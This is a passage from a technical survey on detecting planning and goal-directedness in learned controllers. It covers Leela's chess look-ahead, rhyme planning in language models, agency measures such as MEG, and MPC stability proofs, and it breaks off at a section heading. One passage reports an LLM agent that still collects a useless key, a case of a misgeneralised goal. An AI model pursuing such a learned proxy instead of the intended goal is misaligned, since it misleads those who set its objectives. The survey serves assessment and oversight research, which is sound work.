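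### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a network with a tree search written by engineers. The network can also choose moves by itself, giving every legal move a probability in one pass through 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether this single pass takes future moves into account. They used puzzles that were hard for a weaker network and had one clearly winning line. In such a line, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. If the network chooses the first move without looking ahead, the square where the third move lands should have no special importance.

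To measure each square's importance, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered the network's choice. They then used activation patching, copying the activity of one square at a time from the changed position into the original, and recorded how much less likely the correct first move became. The landing square of the third move had an unusually large effect. They also found a part of the network that carries information from that square back to the landing square of the first move, and cutting this link made the correct move less likely. Probes could also predict the third move from the network's activity.

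These findings concern a single line of play, so they are evidence that the network looks ahead but not that it compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network also considers alternative lines and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

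### When the network overrides its own look-ahead

The 2024 experiments used puzzles that the network solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles it got wrong. For each layer, they worked out which move the network would choose if the computation stopped there. In many puzzles the winning move ranked first in an intermediate layer, and the last layers replaced it with another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, and almost half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

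The researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether an intermediate layer had found the right move by luck. The results were similar, with somewhat smaller effects. The landing square of the third move was again important, and probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting the link from the third move's square to the first's had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links in that part of the network combined.

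The network's look-ahead was working, but something else overrode it. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers gave more weight to safety than its earlier ones did. The researchers then steered the network, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activity, so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

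On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering change also solved about a third of those for which no layer had found the answer, so its effect is not limited to recovering suppressed answers. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had solved before. Puzzle collections contain many winning sacrifices, so a less cautious network will do better on them whether or not it is recovering a suppressed answer. But caution is the most likely cause of the override, since random patterns of the same size helped much less.

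Leela's network was not trained to make these mistakes. It learns to imitate the results of the engine's tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search went to the winning move. The network seems to have learned from ordinary games to prefer cautious moves, and to have applied that preference in positions where caution is wrong.

Finding a search inside a network therefore does not show that the search decides the action. Someone who found Leela's look-ahead and assumed it determined the move would have wrongly predicted the winning move in all 8,648 positions. An assessor should look for situations where the plan and the network's simpler habits would lead to different actions, and count how often the network follows the plan. If the two agree in every test case, as in puzzles that the network solves, the count cannot show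 which one decides the action.

### Planning inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. To write a rhyming line, it could pick each word as it comes and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the last word first and then write a line that leads to it.

The best-documented case of the second kind comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used an auxiliary network to break the model's activity down into features, each standing for a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

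The researchers then suppressed these features and added one for "green". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that this affected the final word only if they did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases, and the rest of the line changed to suit the new ending. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the whole experiment, because the model and the auxiliary network are private.

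Researchers have since looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define a model as planning if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a suitable context first (backward planning). For example, a model about to call someone "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant".

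Researchers tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters choose "a" or "an" to match a noun they have not yet written, such as "accountant". The largest model got "an" right in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article was written, and switching them off made the correct "an" less likely. A medium-sized model can therefore plan one word ahead.

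Rhymes gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from second lines written with and without the change, then asked the model to finish each with the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both, so the words written under the change did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than those written without it.

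Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can read at the line break with what the model uses there, in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced the activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, up to 63% of the lines in Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme. Almost none switched in the other models, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Sokoban's player probe failed in the same way, since it read information that the network made little use of.

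The experiment was small, with five pairs of poems and 20 lines per pair for each layer, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. But Maar and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) used a different method and also found that changing the activity at the line break works in Gemma-3-27B. It also worked in Gemma-2-9B, so size alone does not determine which models store the rhyme there.

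Jacopin made the most direct attempt to repeat the Claude experiment, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's feature at the line break had a strong but short-lived effect. In one setup, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match. These features could have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also took one model, Gemma 2 2B, and replaced all of its activity at the line break with its activity from a poem that differed only in its last word. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was changed, a difference that could easily be chance.

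Jacopin does not think this refutes the Claude result, and an assessor should not either. Jacopin estimates that the open models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size. So far, there is equally good evidence that some language models choose a rhyme before they write the line and that many do not.

Even the positive results do not show search of the kind DRC performs. In the Claude experiment, two candidate words were active at once, but the experiment did not test whether the model predicts how each line would turn out and keeps the better one. A model could choose "rabbit" by association with "carrot" and then write a line that leads to it, without comparing alternatives.

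### What these methods can miss

A probe can find only what the investigator thought to look for. Investigators can easily guess what to look for in Sokoban, because the plan consists of movements between squares and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. They have no such guide when a controller manages a power grid or a conversation.

Even in Sokoban, probing missed part of the plan because of the concepts chosen. Bush and colleagues trained their box probe to predict the next push from each square. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second push well in advance, in separate long-term channels. Even a perfectly accurate probe for the next push would miss that second push.

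In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without letting them see the published results. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings of Bush and colleagues, but missed the finding that the plan grows from both ends. Other automated systems recovered between 0.7 and 2.1 of the findings, largely because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe at the start and never recovered. Automation can make it easier to try many concepts, but a search will still sometimes fail to find a plan because nobody tried the right concept.

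It is also unclear how far the Sokoban results apply to larger systems. The DRC network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, about 20,000 times fewer than Gemma-3-27B, and after two studies they still could not say what 21 of its 96 channels do. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network with a different design. They consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

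An assessor who finds no plan should therefore report which concepts the probes covered, which parts of the network the interventions changed, and how small an effect they could have detected. Jacopin's replacement test, for example, could have detected a switch to the new rhyme in as few as 1.4% of lines, so its null result is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not keep its rhyme at the line break. It is not evidence about other places in the network or other kinds of plan.

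## Deciding whether a controller that plans is an agent

The Sokoban network builds several routes, keeps one and usually acts on it. Whether that makes it an agent depends on the definition, and the same controller counts as an agent under some current definitions but not others. The classification matters because an agent should find new ways to reach its goal when circumstances change. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted a formal test of agency partly for this reason, since the competent pursuit of goals can become harmful in conditions that the designers did not anticipate.

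### Looking for a search and an objective

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. Used as a test of agency, it includes the vehicle's planner but excludes the stored formula computed from it, although both take the same action in every state. The definition also doesn't require the search to affect the controller's actions. In some chess puzzles, Leela's network looks ahead to the winning move but plays a different one. *Selection vs Control* adds that control depends on how effective a system is from the outside, whatever happens inside it, so inspecting the algorithm alone cannot establish control.

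### Asking whether a goal predicts the behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that does not depend on which algorithm a system runs. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three ways of explaining a system. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the system's behaviour from its physical properties, and one who takes the design stance predicts it from how the system was built to work. An observer who takes the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to the system and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett counts a system as an agent if predictions from the intentional stance are useful.

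Treating a chess program as an agent clearly helps us predict its moves. Nobody can follow millions of operations by hand, but anyone who knows the game and assumes the program is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Treating a thermostat as an agent helps much less. Saying that it wants the room at 20 °C lets us predict that the furnace will start at 19 °C, but the switching rule gives the same prediction and is just as short.

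The weakness of this test is that usefulness depends on the observer. An engineer with the vehicle's stored formula can predict every action without mentioning a goal, while someone who only watches the vehicle will predict its actions best by assuming it is trying to reach position 0.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

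The observer first picks a utility function, which scores outcomes. Since even a clumsy system can have a goal, the observer then considers a whole family of policies that pursue this utility with different degrees of competence, each as random as its competence allows. For a single decision, they have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s)).

Here s is what the system observes, U(d, s) is the expected utility of option d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β sets the competence: at 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. With n options,

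MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ],

where E is the average over what the system actually does. For a series of decisions, the terms add up, and the utility of each option includes its later consequences.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, because the policy then matches the mouse, choosing the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

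| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is correct. A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, and MEG doesn't depend on whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese. Doubling the utility doesn't change MEG either, because half the β then fits equally well. MEG is zero if the system can't affect the outcome at all.

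MEG is best interpreted as the amount of evidence for goal-directedness, so it also depends on how hard the task is. MacDermott and colleagues computed it for optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because more policies did well by luck. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36 because the policy still headed for the nearest goal squares.

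Another of their results shows how much MEG depends on its assumptions about how an agent makes mistakes. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility. The likely reason is that, under MEG's assumptions, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this policy made its random moves regardless of how much reward they would lose.

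The choice of outcome matters even more, because any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own actions. Some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. MEG also covers only the situations where it was measured, so the vehicle's planner and its stored formula get the same score until conditions change.

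### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition. It can reduce the flow as well as a valve does, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" uses the example of a mouse standing between two squares on slippery ice. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. Suppose the experimenter changes the cheese's probability of being on the right to 0.1, or changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75. Either change alone swaps the two chances of winning.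 A mouse that learns of the change and starts choosing left passes the test for being an agent.

Further experiments distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter gives out the cheese regardless of where the mouse stands, and the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese. The experimenter can also arrange for the choice to have no effect on anything that follows. An agent that knows this should stop adapting its choice.

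The vehicle is a harder case. Suppose it is at x = 1 and someone reverses its motor, so that x⁺ = x + u becomes x⁺ = x − u.

| Controller | Action | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| stored formula | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| planner with the old model | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| planner with a corrected model | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| formula that an engineer has recomputed | +0.6 | 0.4 |

The definition depends on what a system would do if it were aware of the change. That condition has a clear meaning for a planner, because someone can correct its model without changing its search or objective. The stored formula has no separate model to correct, so someone has to replace the policy itself.

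Whether retraining counts as adaptation by the system depends on whether the system includes the process that produced it. An existing thermostat would not change its behavior if the heater started to cool the room, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most trained policies the same way, counting the training process as an agent but usually not the frozen policy.

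Both verdicts are useful, for different predictions. Retraining should count when predicting what the developer's next version will do, but not when predicting what a deployed controller will do tomorrow, unless that controller keeps training while it runs. Frozen weights don't prove that a controller can't adapt, because a recurrent network can adapt through its internal activity, as the network of Wang and colleagues did on new problems.

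Kenton and colleagues prove that their test finds the right decisions and goals only if agents respond optimally to every change, so a clumsy agent may fail it. The test also requires someone to label which variables are mechanisms, meaning the rules by which causes produce effects. MacDermott and colleagues show that the same causal model can contain an agent or not, depending on those labels.

### Is the goal in the system or in the observer?

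In 2025, two papers argued that no test for agency can be fully objective. Abel and colleagues start from four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that the observer must make a choice before applying each condition, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. For example, an observer can draw a thermostat's boundary in several places. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 °C". A policy that responds to every input looks adaptive to one observer and like a fixed function to another.

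In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their main argument is that the same behavior fits goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Measurement is harder still with two mice, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large. They argue that examining the system's internals doesn't solve the problem, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal and part of the goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow.

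To support the point about mechanisms, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the methods used on the Sokoban network, because those probes read activity instead of raw weights, the network acted in an environment, and the researchers checked the readings by changing the activity and watching what the player did.

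A better reply to the general argument accepts that the observer chooses the frame. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a controller keeps a system within a set of acceptable states, such as a room between 19 and 25 °C, an observer can always interpret the controller as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as measurements arrive. The observer chooses the acceptable set, and a different choice can lead to different beliefs. But the patterns of behaviour that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

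The theorem also shows why finding an interpretation is not enough to show that a controller is an agent. It applies to every successful regulator, and the beliefs may be trivial. Controllers differ in how much an interpretation predicts, which is a question of fact once the observer has fixed the boundary, the outcomes and the candidate goal. Speed likewise depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame can measure it.

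Experiments can often narrow down the goal as well. Offering the mouse bread shows whether it wants cheese in particular or is just hungry. Two candidate goals are indistinguishable only while they call for the same actions in every situation tested, as "go to doors" and "go to red things" do in a maze where every door is red. An assessor should therefore report which goals the tests could not distinguish. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if their users state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

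### Six systems compared

The table applies the criteria to six systems. "Leela's network" means the network choosing moves without the engine's tree search. The entries in the MEG column are inferred from the formula, not measured.

| System | Searches over an explicit objective | Assuming a goal helps prediction | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Adapts, counting designers or training | MEG |
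|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thermostat | no | hardly | no | yes | high for room temperature |
| precomputed formula | no | yes, until conditions change | no | yes | high for distance to target |
| receding-horizon planner | yes | yes | yes, once its model is right | yes | same as the formula |
| program that prints plans for people | yes | yes, for what it prints | no | probably | zero if nobody uses the plans |
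| Sokoban network | mostly | yes | to new walls, but probably not to new rules | yes | high for solved levels |
| Leela's network | partly | usually | no | yes | high for winning, lower where it overrides its look-ahead |

The formula and the planner get the same result on MEG, and on adaptation when designers or training are included, but they differ on the other three criteria. Their past behaviour is identical, so measuring it can't distinguish them. The difference appears only in their code or after a change.

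Suppose the printing program searches a road map for the fastest route and prints it. When a road closes and the map shows the closure, the program prints a different route. It would print that route even if it had information that nobody would read it. So although the change looks like adaptation, the printing is not a decision made for the sake of its effects by Kenton and colleagues' second check. The result differs under MEG, because the score for drivers' travel time rises from zero as soon as drivers follow the routes, even though the program hasn't changed.

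The Sokoban network finds new routes in levels with new walls. This counts as adaptation if the walls are considered part of how the world works, but if they are considered something the network observes, it is applying a fixed policy to a new input. Changing the rules, for example by making boxes slide two squares when pushed, would be a clearer test. The network has no obvious way to learn such a rule with its weights frozen, though its memory might allow it to.

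### Four conditions for a planner

None of the criteria was designed for planning controllers in particular. For those, a combination works better than any one alone. A planning controller is an agent to the extent that:

1. its search decides the action
2. it scores options by their predicted effects on the environment
3. it repeats the loop with feedback
4. its behaviour changes when the objective or the consequences of its actions change

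If the search does not decide the action, knowing the plan doesn't help anyone predict what the controller will do. This happens in the puzzles where Leela's network overrides its look-ahead. The same would be true if a separate safety rule always replaced a planner's output.

Requiring a search to score its options by their predicted effects excludes searches whose objective concerns only their own output. This rules out a program that looks for the shortest way to write a formula, even though it has an explicit objective. MEG has the same problem when the outcome is the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the top score.

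Feedback lets a controller keep pursuing a target after something goes wrong. When a push left the vehicle at 0.7 instead of 0.4, the controller that measured again corrected for it, which a printed plan can't do. But if drivers report delays and the program sends them new routes, the program and drivers form a loop, and the combined system may meet the condition. One objection to this condition is that the mice above make a single choice and still pass both formal tests. Missing feedback is a reason to expect less persistence, but it doesn't show that a controller is safe, because a single irreversible action can do great harm.

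The last condition distinguishes a planner from a record of its past choices, as the reversed motor example did. A controller can meet only half of this condition. LeWM takes different actions when given a new goal image, but its model stays fixed after training, so it does not adapt to an arm that moves differently.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar list of conditions for what it calls functional agency: a system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. The paper treats each condition as a matter of degree and excludes the thermostat because it can't adapt. The list doesn't include search, so a robotic gripper that adjusts its grasp based on past successes and failures can qualify without comparing plans. This definition suits a survey of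 all agents, but an assessor examining a planner can also use the four conditions above to decide where to look.

Meeting all four conditions doesn't make a controller dangerous. A planning thermostat that kept refitting its heat model would meet them, and its objective would still be to keep the house warm and the gas bill low. Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as autonomy in choosing the means to a goal given from outside, which is a weaker condition than choosing one's own goals.

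### What the horizon does to goals

A planner's objective does not fully determine which goals it pursues, because the planner counts only what falls within its horizon or in its terminal cost. Suppose a delivery robot can deliver one parcel per step by hand, or spend three steps fetching a cart and then deliver three per step. If it maximizes deliveries within its horizon and has no terminal cost, it will fetch the cart only when the horizon is at least five steps.

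| Horizon | Parcels by hand | Parcels if it fetches the cart first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | by hand |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | by hand |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | cart |
| 10 | 10 | 21 | cart |

With a horizon of four and no terminal cost, the robot never fetches the cart, just as the controller at the foot of the hill waited forever. In general, a planner with horizon N never chooses a detour that raises its cost now and brings a benefit only after step N, unless the terminal cost accounts for that benefit.

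A learned terminal cost can lead a controller with a short horizon to choose actions that help only later. Suppose the shift lasts ten steps, the horizon is one step, and a value function correctly estimates how many parcels the robot can still deliver. If the robot first delivers one parcel by hand, it can then fetch the cart and deliver at most 18 more in the remaining nine steps, for a total of 19. If it starts towards the cart at once, it can deliver 21, so it starts towards the cart.

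A planner with a short horizon can still take later outcomes into account. MuZero and TD-MPC2 both do this by using learned values to estimate the return beyond the horizon. A second planner that sets nearer goals, like the one that helped V-JEPA 2-AC pick up cups, can have the same effect.

How the value function was trained determines which distant payoffs count. If the robot's value function was trained in a warehouse without carts, it may estimate nine more parcels after either first step. Carrying by hand then scores 10 and setting off for the cart scores 9, so the robot keeps carrying by hand. A value function may also err the other way and give a high score to something that merely accompanied success in training. An assessor who reads only the stage cost and the horizon will miss both problems. A direct check is to compare the terminal costs of states that differ only in their long-term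 prospects, such as the same position with and without a cart.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a controller's decisions can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's outcome, provided that the observer considers every possible utility function over each. An assessor can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the final outcome. This evidence does not show which goal the controller has, because a robot that reliably fetches carts might be aiming to get parcels or just carts. To find out, the assessor can make carts useless, let the robot observe this, and see whether it still fetches them.

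### Telling a wrong model from a wrong goal

A controller that does the wrong thing may have the right goal but a wrong model of the situation. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves left when its target is on the right. If its internal map shows the target on the left, the map explains the mistake. If the map is correct, the assessor has to look for the cause in the goal or the search.

| Best move on the true map | Best move on the controller's own map | Likely explanation |
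|---|---|---|
| no | yes | wrong model |
| no | no | wrong goal or poor search |
| yes | no | luck, or a misread map |

An assessor can read the predicted outcome of every plan from a log if the planner has a built-in model, but with a language model, the assessor first has to recover its internal map. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered such a map from GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a complete grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

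The researchers recorded the model's internal activity before it began to reason about a move, then used a probe on that activity to predict what was in each square. The probe got about 70% of squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but was poor at identifying walls. The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves.

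On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal model of the grid. The share varied from 88.4% in fairly open grids to 37.4% in mazes.

These figures probably overstate how much the map explains. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so a mistaken move can match a mistaken map by chance. The true grid also predicted about 87% of the moves, more than the decoded map did, so the probe seems to have lost information that the model used. When the researchers replaced parts of the model's activity to move the goal or the player, its choices changed only if they did this in all layers at once, so the map that the probe reads may not be the one that determines the move.

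The same study found errors that looked more like a problem with the goal. In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This test is similar to making carts useless, and the model partly failed it.

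### Grading agency by what the controller may change

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) instead defines five levels by how much of the control system an AI may change while it runs. Each level includes the powers of the levels below.

| Level | What the AI may change during operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | a fixed control law |
| 2 | its memory and the controller's parameters | a controller that adjusts its own gains |
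| 3 | which ready-made strategy or tool it uses | calling a route optimiser when tracking gets worse |
| 4 | how the parts of the system connect | adding a state estimator and a planner |
| 5 | the objective and the design itself | setting new goals during operation |

In their terms, a system with a fixed control law can be fully autonomous, since it runs without anyone's help, and still have no agency. This grading can disagree with the other criteria. A receding-horizon planner with a fixed model and a fixed cost is at level 1, like the thermostat, however far ahead it plans. A simple controller that tunes its own parameters is at level 2, although it never compares two plans. A planner that updates its model as it runs is also at level 2.

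The levels are therefore a poor guide to whether a controller pursues a goal, but a good guide to how long an assessment stays valid. A level 1 planner does not change after it is tested. At level 2, the controller's parameters can drift from their tested values, and at level 4 it may contain parts that were not connected during the test. At level 5, even a correct finding about the controller's goal can go out of date. Eslami and Yu limit this by letting the AI choose only from a set of admissible designs and objectives that engineers fix before deployment. An assessor has to examine the whole set, because the controller can switch to another objective in it after the test.

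## Checking stability, with a correct model and with a wrong one

An assessor may know exactly which goal a planning controller pursues and still not know whether the controller will reach it. Even with a correct model and a search that always finds the best plan, the controller can drive its environment away from the target. A wrong model adds more ways to fail, although feedback corrects for many of the model's errors.

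### An unstable loop with a correct model

Suppose that any deviation from the target doubles at every step unless the controller acts, so x⁺ = 2x + u. The controller looks one step ahead, with a stage cost of x² + u², a terminal cost of p·x² and no limits on its actions. It therefore minimises

x² + u² + p(2x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2px/(1 + p), and the next state is

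x⁺ = 2x/(1 + p).

| p | Next state | State after ten steps from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 17.8 |
| 1 | x | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5x | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.33x | 0.00002 |

With p = 0, the best plan is to do nothing, as it was for the vehicle with a one-step horizon and no terminal cost. The search solves this problem correctly at every step, but the state still doubles each time. The loop converges only if p is above 1.

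A longer horizon also helps. With no terminal cost, the next state is 2x for a horizon of one, x for two, 0.5x for three and 0.4x for four. A horizon of two gives the same result as p = 1 in the table, because the stage cost of the extra step acts as a terminal cost of x².

### The standard stability theorem

Engineers rarely work out the closed loop by hand as above. They usually rely on a theorem, which Rawlings presents for nonlinear models with limits on actions and states. The designer adds a terminal set, a region around the target in which every plan has to end. The theorem assumes a correct model and four further conditions:

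- The model and the costs are continuous. At the target, a zero action keeps the state where it is and costs nothing.
- The allowed actions form a closed and bounded set that includes zero, and the terminal set is closed and has the target in its interior.
- The stage cost is at least some amount that grows with the distance from the target.
- From every state x in the terminal set, some allowed action u leads to a state x⁺ that is also in the set, with V_f(x⁺) + ℓ(x, u) ≤ V_f(x).

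If these conditions hold, the target is asymptotically stable, which means that a state that starts near the target stays near it, and that the state converges to the target from anywhere an allowed plan exists.

Most of the design work goes into the last condition, which requires a safe action that lowers the terminal cost by at least the action's stage cost. Applying this condition at each successive state shows that V_f(x) must be at least the total cost of steering from x to the target. A terminal cost can therefore satisfy the condition if it overestimates this total, but not if it underestimates it.

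In the doubling example, the action u = −2x reaches the target in one step at a stage cost of x² + 4x² = 5x². A terminal cost of 5x² is therefore high enough. A cheaper safe action lowers the requirement a little. The smallest possible value of ℓ(x, u) + V_f(x⁺) is x² + 4px²/(1 + p), so the condition becomes

1 + 4p/(1 + p) ≤ p, or p² − 4p − 1 ≥ 0,

which holds for p of at least 2 + √5, about 4.24. At exactly that value, the terminal cost equals the lowest possible cost of the whole future. But the loop is stable for every p above 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient and not necessary. (The example has no limits on its actions, but limits wide enough never to matter near the target would change nothing there.)

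### Why the optimal cost falls at every step

Let V*(x) be the cost of the best plan from x. The proof compares this cost before and after one step.

1. At x, the search finds the best plan u(0), …, u(N−1). It costs V*(x) and ends at a state x(N) in the terminal set.
2. The controller carries out u(0). The model is correct, so the state is now x(1), as predicted.
3. A plan for x(1) is available without a new search. Drop u(0), keep the other actions, and append the safe action for x(N). This plan is allowed because the safe action keeps the last state in the terminal set.
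4. The shifted plan saves the stage cost ℓ(x, u(0)) and the old terminal cost V_f(x(N)). It adds the stage cost of the safe action and a new terminal cost. By the last condition, the two additions are no larger than V_f(x(N)), so the shifted plan costs at most V*(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)).
5. The best plan from x(1) costs no more than the shifted one. Therefore V*(x(1)) ≤ V*(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)).

The optimal cost thus falls at every step by at least that step's stage cost. It can't go below zero, so the stage costs sum to no more than V* at the start, and they must shrink towards zero. Since the stage cost grows with distance from the target, the state converges to the target. It also stays close if it starts close, because V* is small near the target, since repeating the safe action from there gives a total cost of at most V_f(x).

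A function that decreases this way is called a Lyapunov function. It works like the energy of a swinging pendulum, which friction reduces until the pendulum hangs still.

In the doubling example with p = 5 and x = 1, the best plan has a cost of 4.33. The controller incurs a stage cost of 3.78 and reaches x = 0.33. The remaining 0.56 is the cost of the shifted plan, which here consists only of the safe action, −0.67. The new search finds a plan with a cost of 0.48.

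### Imperfect searches and learned costs

Nonlinear problems often have many locally good plans, and a search may not find the best one in the time available. The proof doesn't need the best plan, because step 5 requires only a plan whose cost is no higher than that of the shifted plan. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, use this fact to design a controller that starts each search from the shifted plan and returns that plan if it finds none with a lower cost. Close to the target, the controller also requires that a plan's cost be no higher than V_f(x). They prove that this controller is stable even if its searches never find an optimum.

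A planner that samples candidate plans, as LeWM does, could include the shifted plan among them and keep the best-scoring plan it has seen. LeWM does neither, so its new plan can be worse than the rest of the old one.

The theorem still would not cover LeWM after that change, because LeWM has no stage cost, and without one the proof shows only that the optimal cost never rises. For planners that use a learned value function as terminal cost, the problem is instead that training errors can make the value too low in some states. An assessor can sample states in the terminal set and look for an action in each that satisfies the last condition. If any sampled state has no such action, the theorem does not apply, but the loop may still be stable.

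The vehicle with x⁺ = x + u is such a case. Its terminal cost, ½x², is less than the lowest possible cost of the future, about 0.809x², so the condition fails. As the vehicle moves from 1 to 0.4, its optimal cost falls by 0.672, from 0.8 to 0.128. This is slightly less than the stage cost of 0.68 that the theorem would require, but the cost keeps falling and the vehicle converges.

### Actions that are stronger, weaker or reversed

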